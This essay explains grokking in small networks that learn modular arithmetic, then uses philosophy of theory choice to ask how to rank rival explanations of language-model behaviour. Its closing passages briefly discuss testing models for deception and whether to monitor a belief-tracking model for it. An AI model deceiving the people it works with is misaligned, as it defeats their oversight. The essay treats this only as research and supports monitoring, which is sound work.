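Nobody can fully trace the mechanism inside a large AI agent, but researchers have come close with small networks that learn arithmetic. Some of these networks first store the answers to their training examples and later compute the same answers by a rule. The explanation "it memorized the answers" is therefore true early in training, and "it computes them" is true later. Researchers can tell which explanation is true at each stage and compare it with the one each proposed scale ranks lower.

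### Generalizing long after memorizing

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported this pattern in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 90 + 10 is 3. They trained a small transformer on half of the table of answers for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. The numbers were arbitrary symbols to the network, so the task was a bit like a Sudoku puzzle.

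The network got nearly every training example right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of learning the rest of the table until about step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to get the rest right. Power and colleagues called this late change grokking. Networks with less data took longer. In a task that involved combining shuffles of five objects, where networks saw 25–30% of the table, removing one percent of the data increased the time they took by 40–50%.

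### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the rule that a one-layer transformer learns for addition modulo 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) pairs of numbers, or about 3,830 pairs.

The network places each number on a circle. The number *a* has the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and the network represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines two numbers by the trigonometric identities

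cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

Take 3 + 4 on a clock with five hours, where each hour is 72°. The number 3 is at 216°, with a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of −0.59. The number 4 is at 288°, with a cosine of 0.31 and a sine of −0.95. The identities give

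cosine of the sum = (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81

sine of the sum = (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the position of 2. The scores for the answers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the network outputs 2.

On a clock with 113 hours, a single circle with *k* = 1 would barely separate the correct answer, which would score 1, from its neighbors, which would score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbors score about −2 each.

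A sum of such scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the error sharply, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Other designs can learn a similar rule. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, found the same identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures of letters.

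Nanda and colleagues could also follow the two solutions during training, by checking how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. They found three phases, measured in epochs, or passes through the training data:

| Epochs | What changed inside the network | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | It memorized the training pairs | Low |
| 1,400–9,400 | The rule formed alongside the stored answers | Still low |
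| 9,400–14,000 | Training removed the stored answers | Rose suddenly to nearly 100% |

The network answered the training pairs correctly from early on, so those answers alone can't show which solution it was using. Someone who always ranked memorizing lower and applied Morgan's canon to those answers would have been right about the network at epoch 1,400 and wrong at epoch 14,000. New pairs are a better test, but they would have been misleading at epoch 9,000, when the network had largely formed the rule but still got them wrong. The circuit for the rule was competent, but another circuit interfered with it.

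### Why training replaces correct answers

A network can replace a memorized solution with a general rule even when the memorized solution already gets every training example right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that this happens because the rule produces the same answers with smaller weights.

A network gives each possible answer a score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the right answer has a logit of 10 and the other 112 have logits of 0, the right answer has a probability of 99.5%. A logit of 15 raises this to 99.997%, so training can still reduce the error by raising the logits, which usually means making the parameters larger. But researchers who train these networks normally also use weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Training then minimizes

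average error + (*α*/2)‖*θ*‖²

Here ‖*θ*‖ is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty.

Varma and colleagues define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given parameter norm. Suppose the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 50 to give the right answers a logit of 15, while the generalizing circuit needs only 30. The penalty on the norm is then 1,250*α* for the memorizing circuit and 450*α* for the generalizing one, so training can lower the total loss by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one. The network memorizes first because the generalizing circuit develops more slowly. In simulations, the network generalized without delay when the two circuits developed at the same speed, and it never generalized when the generalizing circuit was less efficient.

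Efficiency depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit has to store more for nearly every new example, so it needs a larger norm to produce the same logits, while a rule already covers the new examples. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient with very few examples, and the rule with many. Varma and colleagues call the point where the two are equally efficient the critical dataset size.

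One test compared networks that could only memorize, because they were trained on random labels, with networks that relied almost entirely on the rule. As the dataset grew, the norm needed to produce a given logit rose in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the networks that used the rule. But the results varied a lot with the random starting values, and the best memorizing circuits were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

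The theory also predicted that a network could go back to memorizing, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until the networks had learned the rule, then continued training them on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero. The change was sharp and happened at the same subset size regardless of the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicted.

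Ungrokking is a problem for a scale that ranks solutions by the order in which a network learns them, because the network memorizes after it has learned the rule. It may not have memorized before learning the rule either, since Nanda and colleagues found that networks with enough data improved on training and test pairs at the same time.

Close to the critical size, a network might also learn a mixture of the two circuits. To look for this, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, a range somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At least six showed semi-grokking, a late improvement that stops partway, and one of these got 83% of new pairs right. "It memorized" and "it computes" are both partly true of such a network, so a rule that requires choosing one would give the wrong answer either way.

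### Does the parameter norm decide?

The efficiency theory relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues trained the network in their most dramatic example without it. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suspect that the training procedure itself has a similar bias. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while their parameter norm kept rising. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites similar results for modular addition and handwritten digits.

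These results show that grokking doesn't require a falling norm, but not that the rule is less efficient. Efficiency is the size of the logits a circuit produces per unit of norm. Without a penalty, training can keep raising the logits, so the norm may rise even while the network moves to a more efficient circuit.

Other evidence does connect the norm with when grokking happens. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five networks of the same width generalized at similar norms, though they took different amounts of time to reach them. But a common norm could accompany grokking without causing it, and *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) calls the consensus about such a threshold "purely observational". *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and stops the network from lowering its error just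 by scaling up its parameters. On that account, weight decay removes an obstacle to generalizing, and the efficiency of the two circuits matters less.

### Counting the bits

The parameter norm measures how large the parameters are, not how many bits it takes to specify them, so description length has to be measured separately. For example, a parameter of exactly 8 adds more to the norm than one of 0.5731, but takes fewer digits to write down.

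One of 113 possible answers takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82, bits. If the investigator already has the list of training pairs, a table of answers for 3,830 pairs takes about 26,100 bits. Suppose the rule takes 1,000 bits. This is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since 1,000 bits is 125 characters at eight bits each, enough for a short Python program that scores every answer on five circles. The table is shorter when

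6.82*n* < 1,000

so the two descriptions break even at about 147 pairs. "It memorized the answers" is the lower explanation of a network trained on 100 pairs, and "it computes them" is the lower explanation of one trained on 200. A longer rule would move the break-even point but not remove it.

This break-even point is far below 1,500 pairs, the low end of the range where Varma and colleagues looked for semi-grokking. The rule would need about 10,200 bits to break even at 1,500 pairs. The two thresholds can differ because one comes from comparing bits and the other from comparing norms.

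Both descriptions cover only the training pairs. Once the network also answers new pairs correctly, a table of the training answers no longer explains what it does. The table would need all 12,769 answers, which take about 87,100 bits to store.

DeMoss and colleagues applied their compression method to actual networks trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. The compressed file grew while the network memorized and shrank as it generalized. Networks without weight decay or any similar constraint usually stayed complex and never generalized. By both the curve and the bit count, the rule is the simpler solution at these amounts of data.

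The curve is visible only with good compression. An ordinary compression program gave almost the same file size throughout, and a cruder version of the team's method did not detect the fall in some networks trained with only weight decay. DeMoss and colleagues consider a small norm only one way a network can be simple, because weight decay can leave a lot of fine detail in small parameters. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used another measure of complexity on a 48-layer transformer and also saw a steep fall as it generalized. By then, they could skip the attention heads in the middle layers with almost no loss of accuracy.

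As with any description length, the result depends on the language. In the language of polynomials, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* is very short, yet Power and colleagues' networks memorized it without generalizing in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when they randomly shuffled the labels of the inputs and answers in addition modulo 97. Writing one of the resulting tables as a polynomial takes 9,118 terms, about as many as for a table with no such structure. Networks nevertheless memorized and then generalized in all 30 runs. On the unstructured tables, they fitted the training examples and got almost everything else wrong.

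This makes sense, because the numbers were arbitrary symbols to the network, so shuffling them changes nothing it could use. In a language with instructions for shuffling, the table would also have a fairly short description. Specifying three shuffles of 97 labels takes at most about 1,500 bits, while writing out the whole table takes about 62,000. An investigator who described the tables with polynomials and measured the length of those descriptions would have wrongly predicted which task networks learn.

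### The same rule in 154 neurons or 254

A simple mechanism has few parts, so one might instead count the neurons that each circuit uses. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, tested whether this number belongs to the algorithm. They trained networks to add modulo 31 and examined a layer of 256 neurons. If *a*ⱼ is the size of the outgoing weights of neuron *j*, the effective number of neurons is

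(Σ*a*ⱼ)² / Σ*a*ⱼ²

Two neurons with equal weights count as 2, while two with weights of 3 and 1 count as 1.6.

With a standard learning rule, the networks used about 154 effective neurons. When Sager and colleagues changed the rule so that every neuron received an equally strong correction, the number rose to about 254. Both kinds of network used the same angle-based method to add. Their training errors were within a few percent of each other, and they got 99.8% and 97.6% of new pairs right. Even after a network had grokked, switching to the new learning rule spread its circuit over more than 95% of the neurons within 300 epochs.

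A standard network had about 255 effective neurons when it first fitted its training examples, and between 151 and 172 by the time it generalized. This difference almost disappears with the other learning rule, so the smaller number of neurons in standard networks may not be a good reason to call the general rule lower than memorization.

Deleting neurons to find the smallest circuit that still works doesn't solve this problem. Sager and colleagues removed as many neurons as they could from layers of 2,048 while keeping accuracy above 95%, which left 33 to 98 neurons with the standard learning rule and 138 to 229 with the modified one. The extra neurons in a concentrated network do have some use, since such networks later learned subtraction more than twice as fast.

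### One algorithm or two?

Networks can also add on a circle in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) use the name Clock for the rule that Nanda and colleagues found. They found a second rule in a transformer with fixed attention and named it the Pizza because it works inside the circle.

For 3 + 4 on the five-hour clock, the Pizza averages the two positions, 216° and 288°, to get a point at 252°, slightly inside the circle. Doubling that angle gives 504°, the same position as 144°, so the answer is again 2. The Clock requires multiplying values that depend on the two inputs, while the Pizza requires only absolute values, which the units of an ordinary network can easily produce.

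The Pizza is weaker when two numbers are nearly opposite each other. For 0 + 2, the average is much closer to the center, and the correct answer scores only 0.31, while the Clock would give it 1. Networks compensate by using several circles. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59 and then kept only some of their circles. The Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The Clock network got all of them right with three.

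Zhong and colleagues describe the Clock as familiar and the Pizza as less intuitive, so a scale based on human thought would presumably rank the Pizza lower. But small changes to a network's design or starting values can change which one it learns, and some networks run several imperfect Pizzas at once. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines how a network doubles the angle, a step that Zhong and colleagues had confirmed only by trying every input.

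*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two methods are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 14, for example, only 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and several circles together leave only one. Whether the Clock and the Pizza differ therefore depends on how abstractly an investigator describes them.

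### How each scale ranks the two circuits

The table ranks the memorizing and generalizing circuits for addition modulo 113 with about 3,830 training pairs. A dash means that the scale doesn't determine which circuit is lower.

| Scale | Lower circuit | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Order of learning | Memorizing | The order can reverse, as in ungrokking |
| Parameter count | — | The same network contains both circuits |
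| Parameter norm for a given logit | Generalizing | Memorizing is lower below the critical dataset size |
| Description length | Generalizing | Memorizing is lower below about 147 pairs, if the rule takes 1,000 bits |
| Number of representations | — | It depends on whether each stored answer counts as one |
| Distance from human thought | — | People learn tables by heart and also read clocks |
| Formal class of computation | — | With a fixed modulus, a finite-state machine could do either |
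| Most economical description that predicts the behavior | Generalizing | The behavior must include correct answers to new pairs |

Only the order of learning makes memorizing the lower solution, which is the ranking critics of chatbots usually assume. Parameter norm and description length both make the rule lower here, but they would give different rankings for a network trained on 500 pairs, where the rule is shorter in bits but memorizing probably needs the smaller norm.

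### Does this happen in large models?

Modular addition is an unusually simple case. Varma and colleagues expect large models to have many circuits that each contribute something, such as spelling or grammar, and that differ widely in efficiency and speed of learning. A sharp change requires an inefficient way to memorize that the network learns quickly and an efficient rule that it learns slowly, with nothing in between. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and required a somewhat unusual setup.

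Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied a task closer to what language models do. Given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", a model should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in" without writing out its reasoning. They trained an eight-layer transformer on made-up facts of this kind and many of the conclusions that follow from them, then tested it on other conclusions. The model fitted the training data after about 14,000 training steps, when it got at most 9.2% of the new conclusions right. It needed about 50 times as many steps to get nearly all of them right.

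By swapping internal states between inputs, Wang and colleagues found that the lower layers of the finished model look up the first fact and the upper layers look up the second. Before grokking, the model had probably stored each conclusion separately. They compared the two circuits by how many facts each has to store. With *A* basic facts and *φ* training conclusions for each of them, the totals are

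memorizing: (1 + *φ*)*A*

generalizing: at most 2*A*

The generalizing circuit may need a second copy of each fact because the upper layers can't access what the lower layers have stored. With *φ* = 7.2, memorizing requires storing 8.2*A* facts, while generalizing requires at most 2*A*. Increasing *A* at the same *φ* scales both totals equally, so their ratio stays the same. As this suggests, the model generalized sooner when *φ* was larger, while more data with the same *φ* made no difference.

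This result seems compatible with the idea of a critical dataset size, though Wang and colleagues present it as a correction to that idea. Both depend on how quickly each solution grows with the data. The rule for modular addition stays the same length as the data grow, while a model of separate facts has to store every new one.

Even with the generalizing circuit, the model never learned to combine facts that had appeared in training only on their own and never as part of a conclusion. This was still true after two million steps, apparently because the upper layers had no copy of these facts. The model did generalize to such facts in another task, which involved comparing two things. So the generalizing circuit consists largely of two lookups in a row, and calling it "reasoning" or "retrieval" doesn't settle which new questions it can answer.

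*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports what it calls local grokking in language models trained on ordinary text. The models shift from memorizing to generalizing at different times for different groups of data, and they often take longer to generalize on groups they memorize later. The paper describes this shift as a move to "smarter memorization", in which the model finds knowledge that many examples share and so encodes them more efficiently. If this is right, "it memorized" may be true of a model's answers to one kind of question and false of its answers to another at the same checkpoint. There may also be no sharp boundary between explaining an answer by memorization and explaining it by generalization.

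Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers on several circles, so a large model can end up with a rule related to the one small networks learn. But that finding describes only the finished model and doesn't show whether it memorized sums first. Nanda and colleagues could watch the rule form because they had already worked out the finished circuit and knew which five frequencies to track. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. For most abilities of large models, they haven't yet worked out the completed mechanism.

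## What should decide when the measures disagree?

In the grokking network, memorizing was the lower solution by order of learning, but the rule was lower by parameter norm and description length. An investigator who wants one verdict when measures conflict has to combine them somehow. Philosophers of science call a similar problem theory choice.

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists judge theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but that nothing fixes how much weight each criterion should have. Two scientists could therefore choose different theories without either being irrational. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, raised the more worrying possibility that there is no acceptable way to combine the criteria. He treated each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories, so that he could apply the economist Kenneth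 Arrow's 1951 theorem about voting.

### A vote that goes in a circle

Suppose a language model passes a version of the Sally-Anne false-belief test. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it from the basket to a box, and the model predicts that Sally will look in the basket. It may have stored similar stories and repeated their answer (recall). It may name whichever place the story mentions most often, which here is the basket (counting). Or it may keep a record of where Sally last saw the ball (tracking).

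The rankings in this table are invented to illustrate the problem:

| Measure | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of learning | Counting | Recall | Tracking |
| Number of representations | Tracking | Counting | Recall |
| Formal class of computation | Recall | Tracking | Counting |

Each row could be defended. Networks learn simple word statistics early. Tracking might need only two representations (where the ball is and where Sally last saw it), while counting needs one for each place in the story and recall needs one for each stored story. A finite list is the easiest thing for a machine to hold. A finite-state machine can track a fixed number of places, but counting mentions in stories of any length requires a counter.

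Two of the three measures rank counting below recall, two rank recall below tracking, and two rank tracking below counting. A majority vote among the measures is therefore circular and doesn't identify a lowest explanation. An investigator who compares two explanations and then compares the lower one with the third can get any of the three answers, depending on which pair comes first.

Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Applied to measures and explanations, his conditions are:

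- The rule produces an overall ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If every measure ranks one explanation below another, so does the rule.
- The rule orders any two explanations only by how the measures rank those two, regardless of any third.
- No measure is a dictator, meaning one whose ranking of any two explanations always prevails.

With three or more explanations, no rule meets all four conditions.

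Michael Morreau objected to the first condition, arguing that if one theory is simpler than another, it is necessarily simpler, so a rule need not handle the reverse ranking. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, largely accepted this point. He replied that Arrow's result often survives when the condition is weakened, and that nobody had shown whether it does here. Morreau's point is also less helpful for AI, where some rankings change. Measured by description length, memorizing is lower than following a rule when there are few training examples and higher when there are many.

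### Do the AI measures have comparable magnitudes?

One way to keep a majority vote from going in a circle is to compare only two explanations, as people who invoke Morgan's canon usually do. But in the false-belief example, the result would then depend on which explanation the investigator had failed to think of.

Another option is to choose the explanation that fits the data best and use simplicity only to break ties. The canon normally works this way, since it applies only when both explanations account for the behavior. Okasha sees two difficulties. Real data contain noise, so the theory that fits best may be fitting that noise. And if there are several tie-breakers, someone has to rank them. For the canon, that would mean ranking the measures of "lower", which is the original problem again.

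Okasha thinks the most promising way around Arrow's result is one that the economist Amartya Sen found for voting. Arrow's voters only rank the options, so his rule can't consider whether one voter gains more than another loses. Sen showed that acceptable rules exist if they can use magnitudes that are comparable between voters. Measuring each voter's preferences more finely doesn't help unless the measurements can also be compared between voters.

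Two familiar methods of choosing theories already use quantities that can be weighed against each other. Bayes' rule multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability the theory gives the data. Under the Akaike criterion, a gain of 1 in log-likelihood offsets one extra parameter.

Some of the AI measures have magnitudes too. Description length is measured in bits, once the investigator has chosen a code, and order of learning is measured in training steps. A formal class gives only a ranking, and similarity to human thought barely gives even a ranking. Okasha points out that the measures don't need a common unit. If each has a true zero and is never negative, an investigator can compare percentage changes, which is enough to avoid Arrow's result.

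This allows too many rules. Suppose one explanation takes 200 bits and describes a process that appears after 1,000 training steps, while another takes 100 bits and describes one that appears after 3,000. Multiplying bits by steps makes the first explanation lower (200,000 against 300,000), but squaring the bits first makes the second lower (30 million against 40 million). Both rules meet Arrow's conditions for measures of this kind, and there is no reason to prefer one over the other. Okasha describes this as escaping Arrow's problem only to face Kuhn's, which is that several acceptable rules can rank the same theories differently.

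*Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes another solution, which is to grade theories in shared terms. Someone would still have to decide how many bits and how many training steps should get the same grade. A mathematical argument supports Akaike's exchange rate, but no similar argument connects bits with training steps. Probability is the most defensible common unit, because Morgan's canon is justified only if lower explanations are true more often.

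*Adjudicating and Interpretating Morgan's Canons*, the 2022 conference abstract, cites Okasha and moves in this direction. It counts a theory as more parsimonious only if having less of some feature is a reason to prefer it in that context. When two claims of parsimony conflict, it recommends comparing how well justified each one is and how far the evidence leaves the choice open. It doesn't give a formula for combining the two, but its first requirement would rule out much of the invented vote. A network can represent extra features with few added resources, so a low number of representations is a poor reason to prefer an explanation. A formal class doesn't show what training tends to produce. Order of learning helps mainly when a model stopped training before the later process appeared.

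### Believing only what the evidence supports

Suppose the investigator can also intervene inside the model. In a second story, Sally puts the ball in a drawer before Anne moves it to the box. The investigator finds the internal state that seems to record where Sally last saw the ball, and copies it from the second story into the model's processing of the first. If the model's answer about where Sally will look changes to the drawer, but its answer about where the ball is remains the box, this strongly supports tracking. The first story never mentions a drawer, so neither counting nor recall would predict that change.

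Most comparative psychologists in one survey called Morgan's canon important, but Fitzpatrick would drop it. In 2008 he proposed replacing it with Evidentialism, the principle that we should endorse an explanation only if the evidence favors it over every rival, higher or lower. Before the intervention, an investigator following this principle endorses none of the three explanations unless other evidence favors one. After a clear result, the investigator endorses the tracking explanation.

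Fitzpatrick uses Karl von Frisch's work on honeybees to illustrate how a default preference for lower explanations can hinder discovery. Von Frisch took decades to establish that bees communicate the location of food by dancing. Throughout that time, he could have accepted the lower explanation that bees follow the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch might not have discovered the dance language if he had done so at the start. A default can also become a premise for further theories. *Morgan's canon is not evidence* objects to an account of human memory that relies heavily on the case against episodic memory in animals.

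*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* adds that researchers design lower explanations to fit the same results as higher ones. If the investigator rewords the story to mention the box more often and the model still answers "basket", a critic can suggest that it names the first place mentioned. Each suggestion deserves a test, but no number of tests will be enough if the investigator must exclude every possible shortcut before accepting tracking. Fitzpatrick asks only which explanation is more plausible on balance.

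A similar default exists in AI safety, where researchers test models for abilities such as deception. Some critics say behavior is not evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the model could have it. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) argues that this rule has an absurd consequence.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has an internal record of what each character saw, and that it can't reason about beliefs without one. If it has the record, the chance that it can reason about beliefs is 40%, rising to 80% if it also passes the test. The overall chance before the test is therefore 20% (0.5 × 0.4). If passing were no evidence that the model can reason about beliefs, the chance would still be 20% afterward, so the probability of the record would have to fall to 25% (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2). Passing would then be evidence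 that the model lacks the record, and failing would be evidence that it has one. That is implausible, so it is unreasonable to treat the result as worthless, even if it is reasonable to withhold judgment after a single test about whether the model can reason about beliefs.

Sober's answer is close to Fitzpatrick's. He wrote that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism", a sentence that Millière and Rathkopf apply to language models. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* reports his argument that a preference for simpler minds may lose its intuitive appeal once we look closely at how theories are chosen. If the preference means that simpler minds are more probable, it needs a justification, and he argues that it has none. Darwinian evolution, for example, doesn't provide one.

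Empiricism is good advice about what to do next, but it leaves open what to believe in the meantime. Sober's use of the Akaike criterion for chimpanzees suggests that the investigator could test the model on many stories and use whichever explanation is expected to predict new answers best, without concluding that that explanation describes the mechanism.

### Preferring processes already known to be there

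A more modest version of the canon would favor a lower process only if researchers already know that the system has it. Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, makes the best case for taking such processes seriously, using an experiment in which chimpanzees chose between colored tokens. One color brought food to the chooser and a partner, and the other only to the chooser. The chimpanzees more often chose the color that brought food to both, and the experimenters concluded that they were sensitive to others' needs.

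Heyes noticed that the food was banana wrapped in paper. A chimpanzee heard paper rustle just before eating and could have come to like the sound, as Pavlov's dogs came to like a bell. Choosing food for both itself and a partner produced the sound twice. The chimpanzees chose at random when no partner was present, which also fits this explanation. Heyes thinks researchers should have considered it because associative learning is so widespread. But she wants it treated as a contender, "not as a default winner", so an investigator who favors the familiar process goes further than she does.

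For the false-belief test, a local preference would favor counting words if researchers had already found that the model does this. But later findings can change which explanation it favors. *Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads" in the Pythia models, attention heads that help a model distinguish facts from personal beliefs and beliefs attributed to others. Disabling the heads confirmed their roles, and similar heads turned up in OLMo, another family of language models. In these models, a local preference might no longer favor counting words over tracking beliefs.

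These heads handle beliefs that someone states, whereas in the Sally story the model has to infer a belief from what Sally saw. Also, even if a model has a process, it may not have used it for a particular answer. The drawer experiment addresses this by checking whether the answer changes.

### Setting the odds from training

A Bayesian investigator would start with how often this kind of training produces each process. Suppose 70% of comparable models count, 10% recall and 20% track. All three explanations predict success on the original story, so passing it leaves these probabilities unchanged. The investigator then rewords the story to mention the box more often. Suppose the chance of still answering "basket" is 5% for a model that counts, 30% for one that recalls and 90% for one that tracks. For the drawer experiment, suppose the predicted result has an 80% chance if the model tracks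 and a 5% chance otherwise. If both tests succeed, the probabilities are:

| Explanation | After the original story | After the reworded story | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 70% | 14% | 1% |
| Recall | 10% | 12% | 1% |
| Tracking | 20% | 73% | 98% |

The first column is the weak point. Researchers can train hundreds of small networks and count what they learn, but few can afford to do this with a large language model. The bias of untrained networks toward simple functions gives some guidance, but it can't distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same output for every input. *Mechanist* traces how belief heads form during Pythia's training. Results like this could eventually supply the numbers for the first column, but a few model families are a small sample.

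An investigator who started with 88% for counting, 10% for recall and 2% for tracking would reach only 20% for tracking after the reworded story, compared with 73% for the first investigator. After the intervention, this investigator would be at 80% and the first at 98%. The starting probabilities matter a great deal when there are no good experiments to reduce their effect.

### When no experiment can decide

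The four answers differ most when a decisive test is unavailable, for example because only the developer can see inside the model.

| Approach | Before the intervention | After it supports tracking | If no decisive experiment exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick's Evidentialism | Endorse none of the three | Endorse tracking | Withhold judgment |
| Sober's empiricism | Test more stories | Accept tracking on that evidence | Use the best predictor without treating it as the mechanism |
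| Local preference | Lean toward a process known to be present | Accept tracking | Keep leaning, unless new processes turn up |
| Bayesian | Give each explanation a probability | Raise the probability of tracking | Give probabilities and say how far they depend on the prior |

Fitzpatrick and the Bayesian disagree less than their entries in the table imply. Fitzpatrick counts background information as evidence, and accepts that it can make a lower explanation more probable from the start. He thinks, for example, that a fruit fly, with its tiny brain, probably can't think about its own thoughts. Reliable figures on what training produces would be evidence of this kind. Without them, the Bayesian still has to choose a probability, and withholding judgment seems more honest than presenting a guess as a measurement.

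A developer can't always wait, however. A model that tracks what people believe may be better at deceiving them, so the developer has to decide whether to monitor it for deception. The two Bayesian investigators reached probabilities of 20% and 73% after the reworded story, but even 20% may be enough to justify monitoring if it takes little effort and undetected deception would do serious harm.
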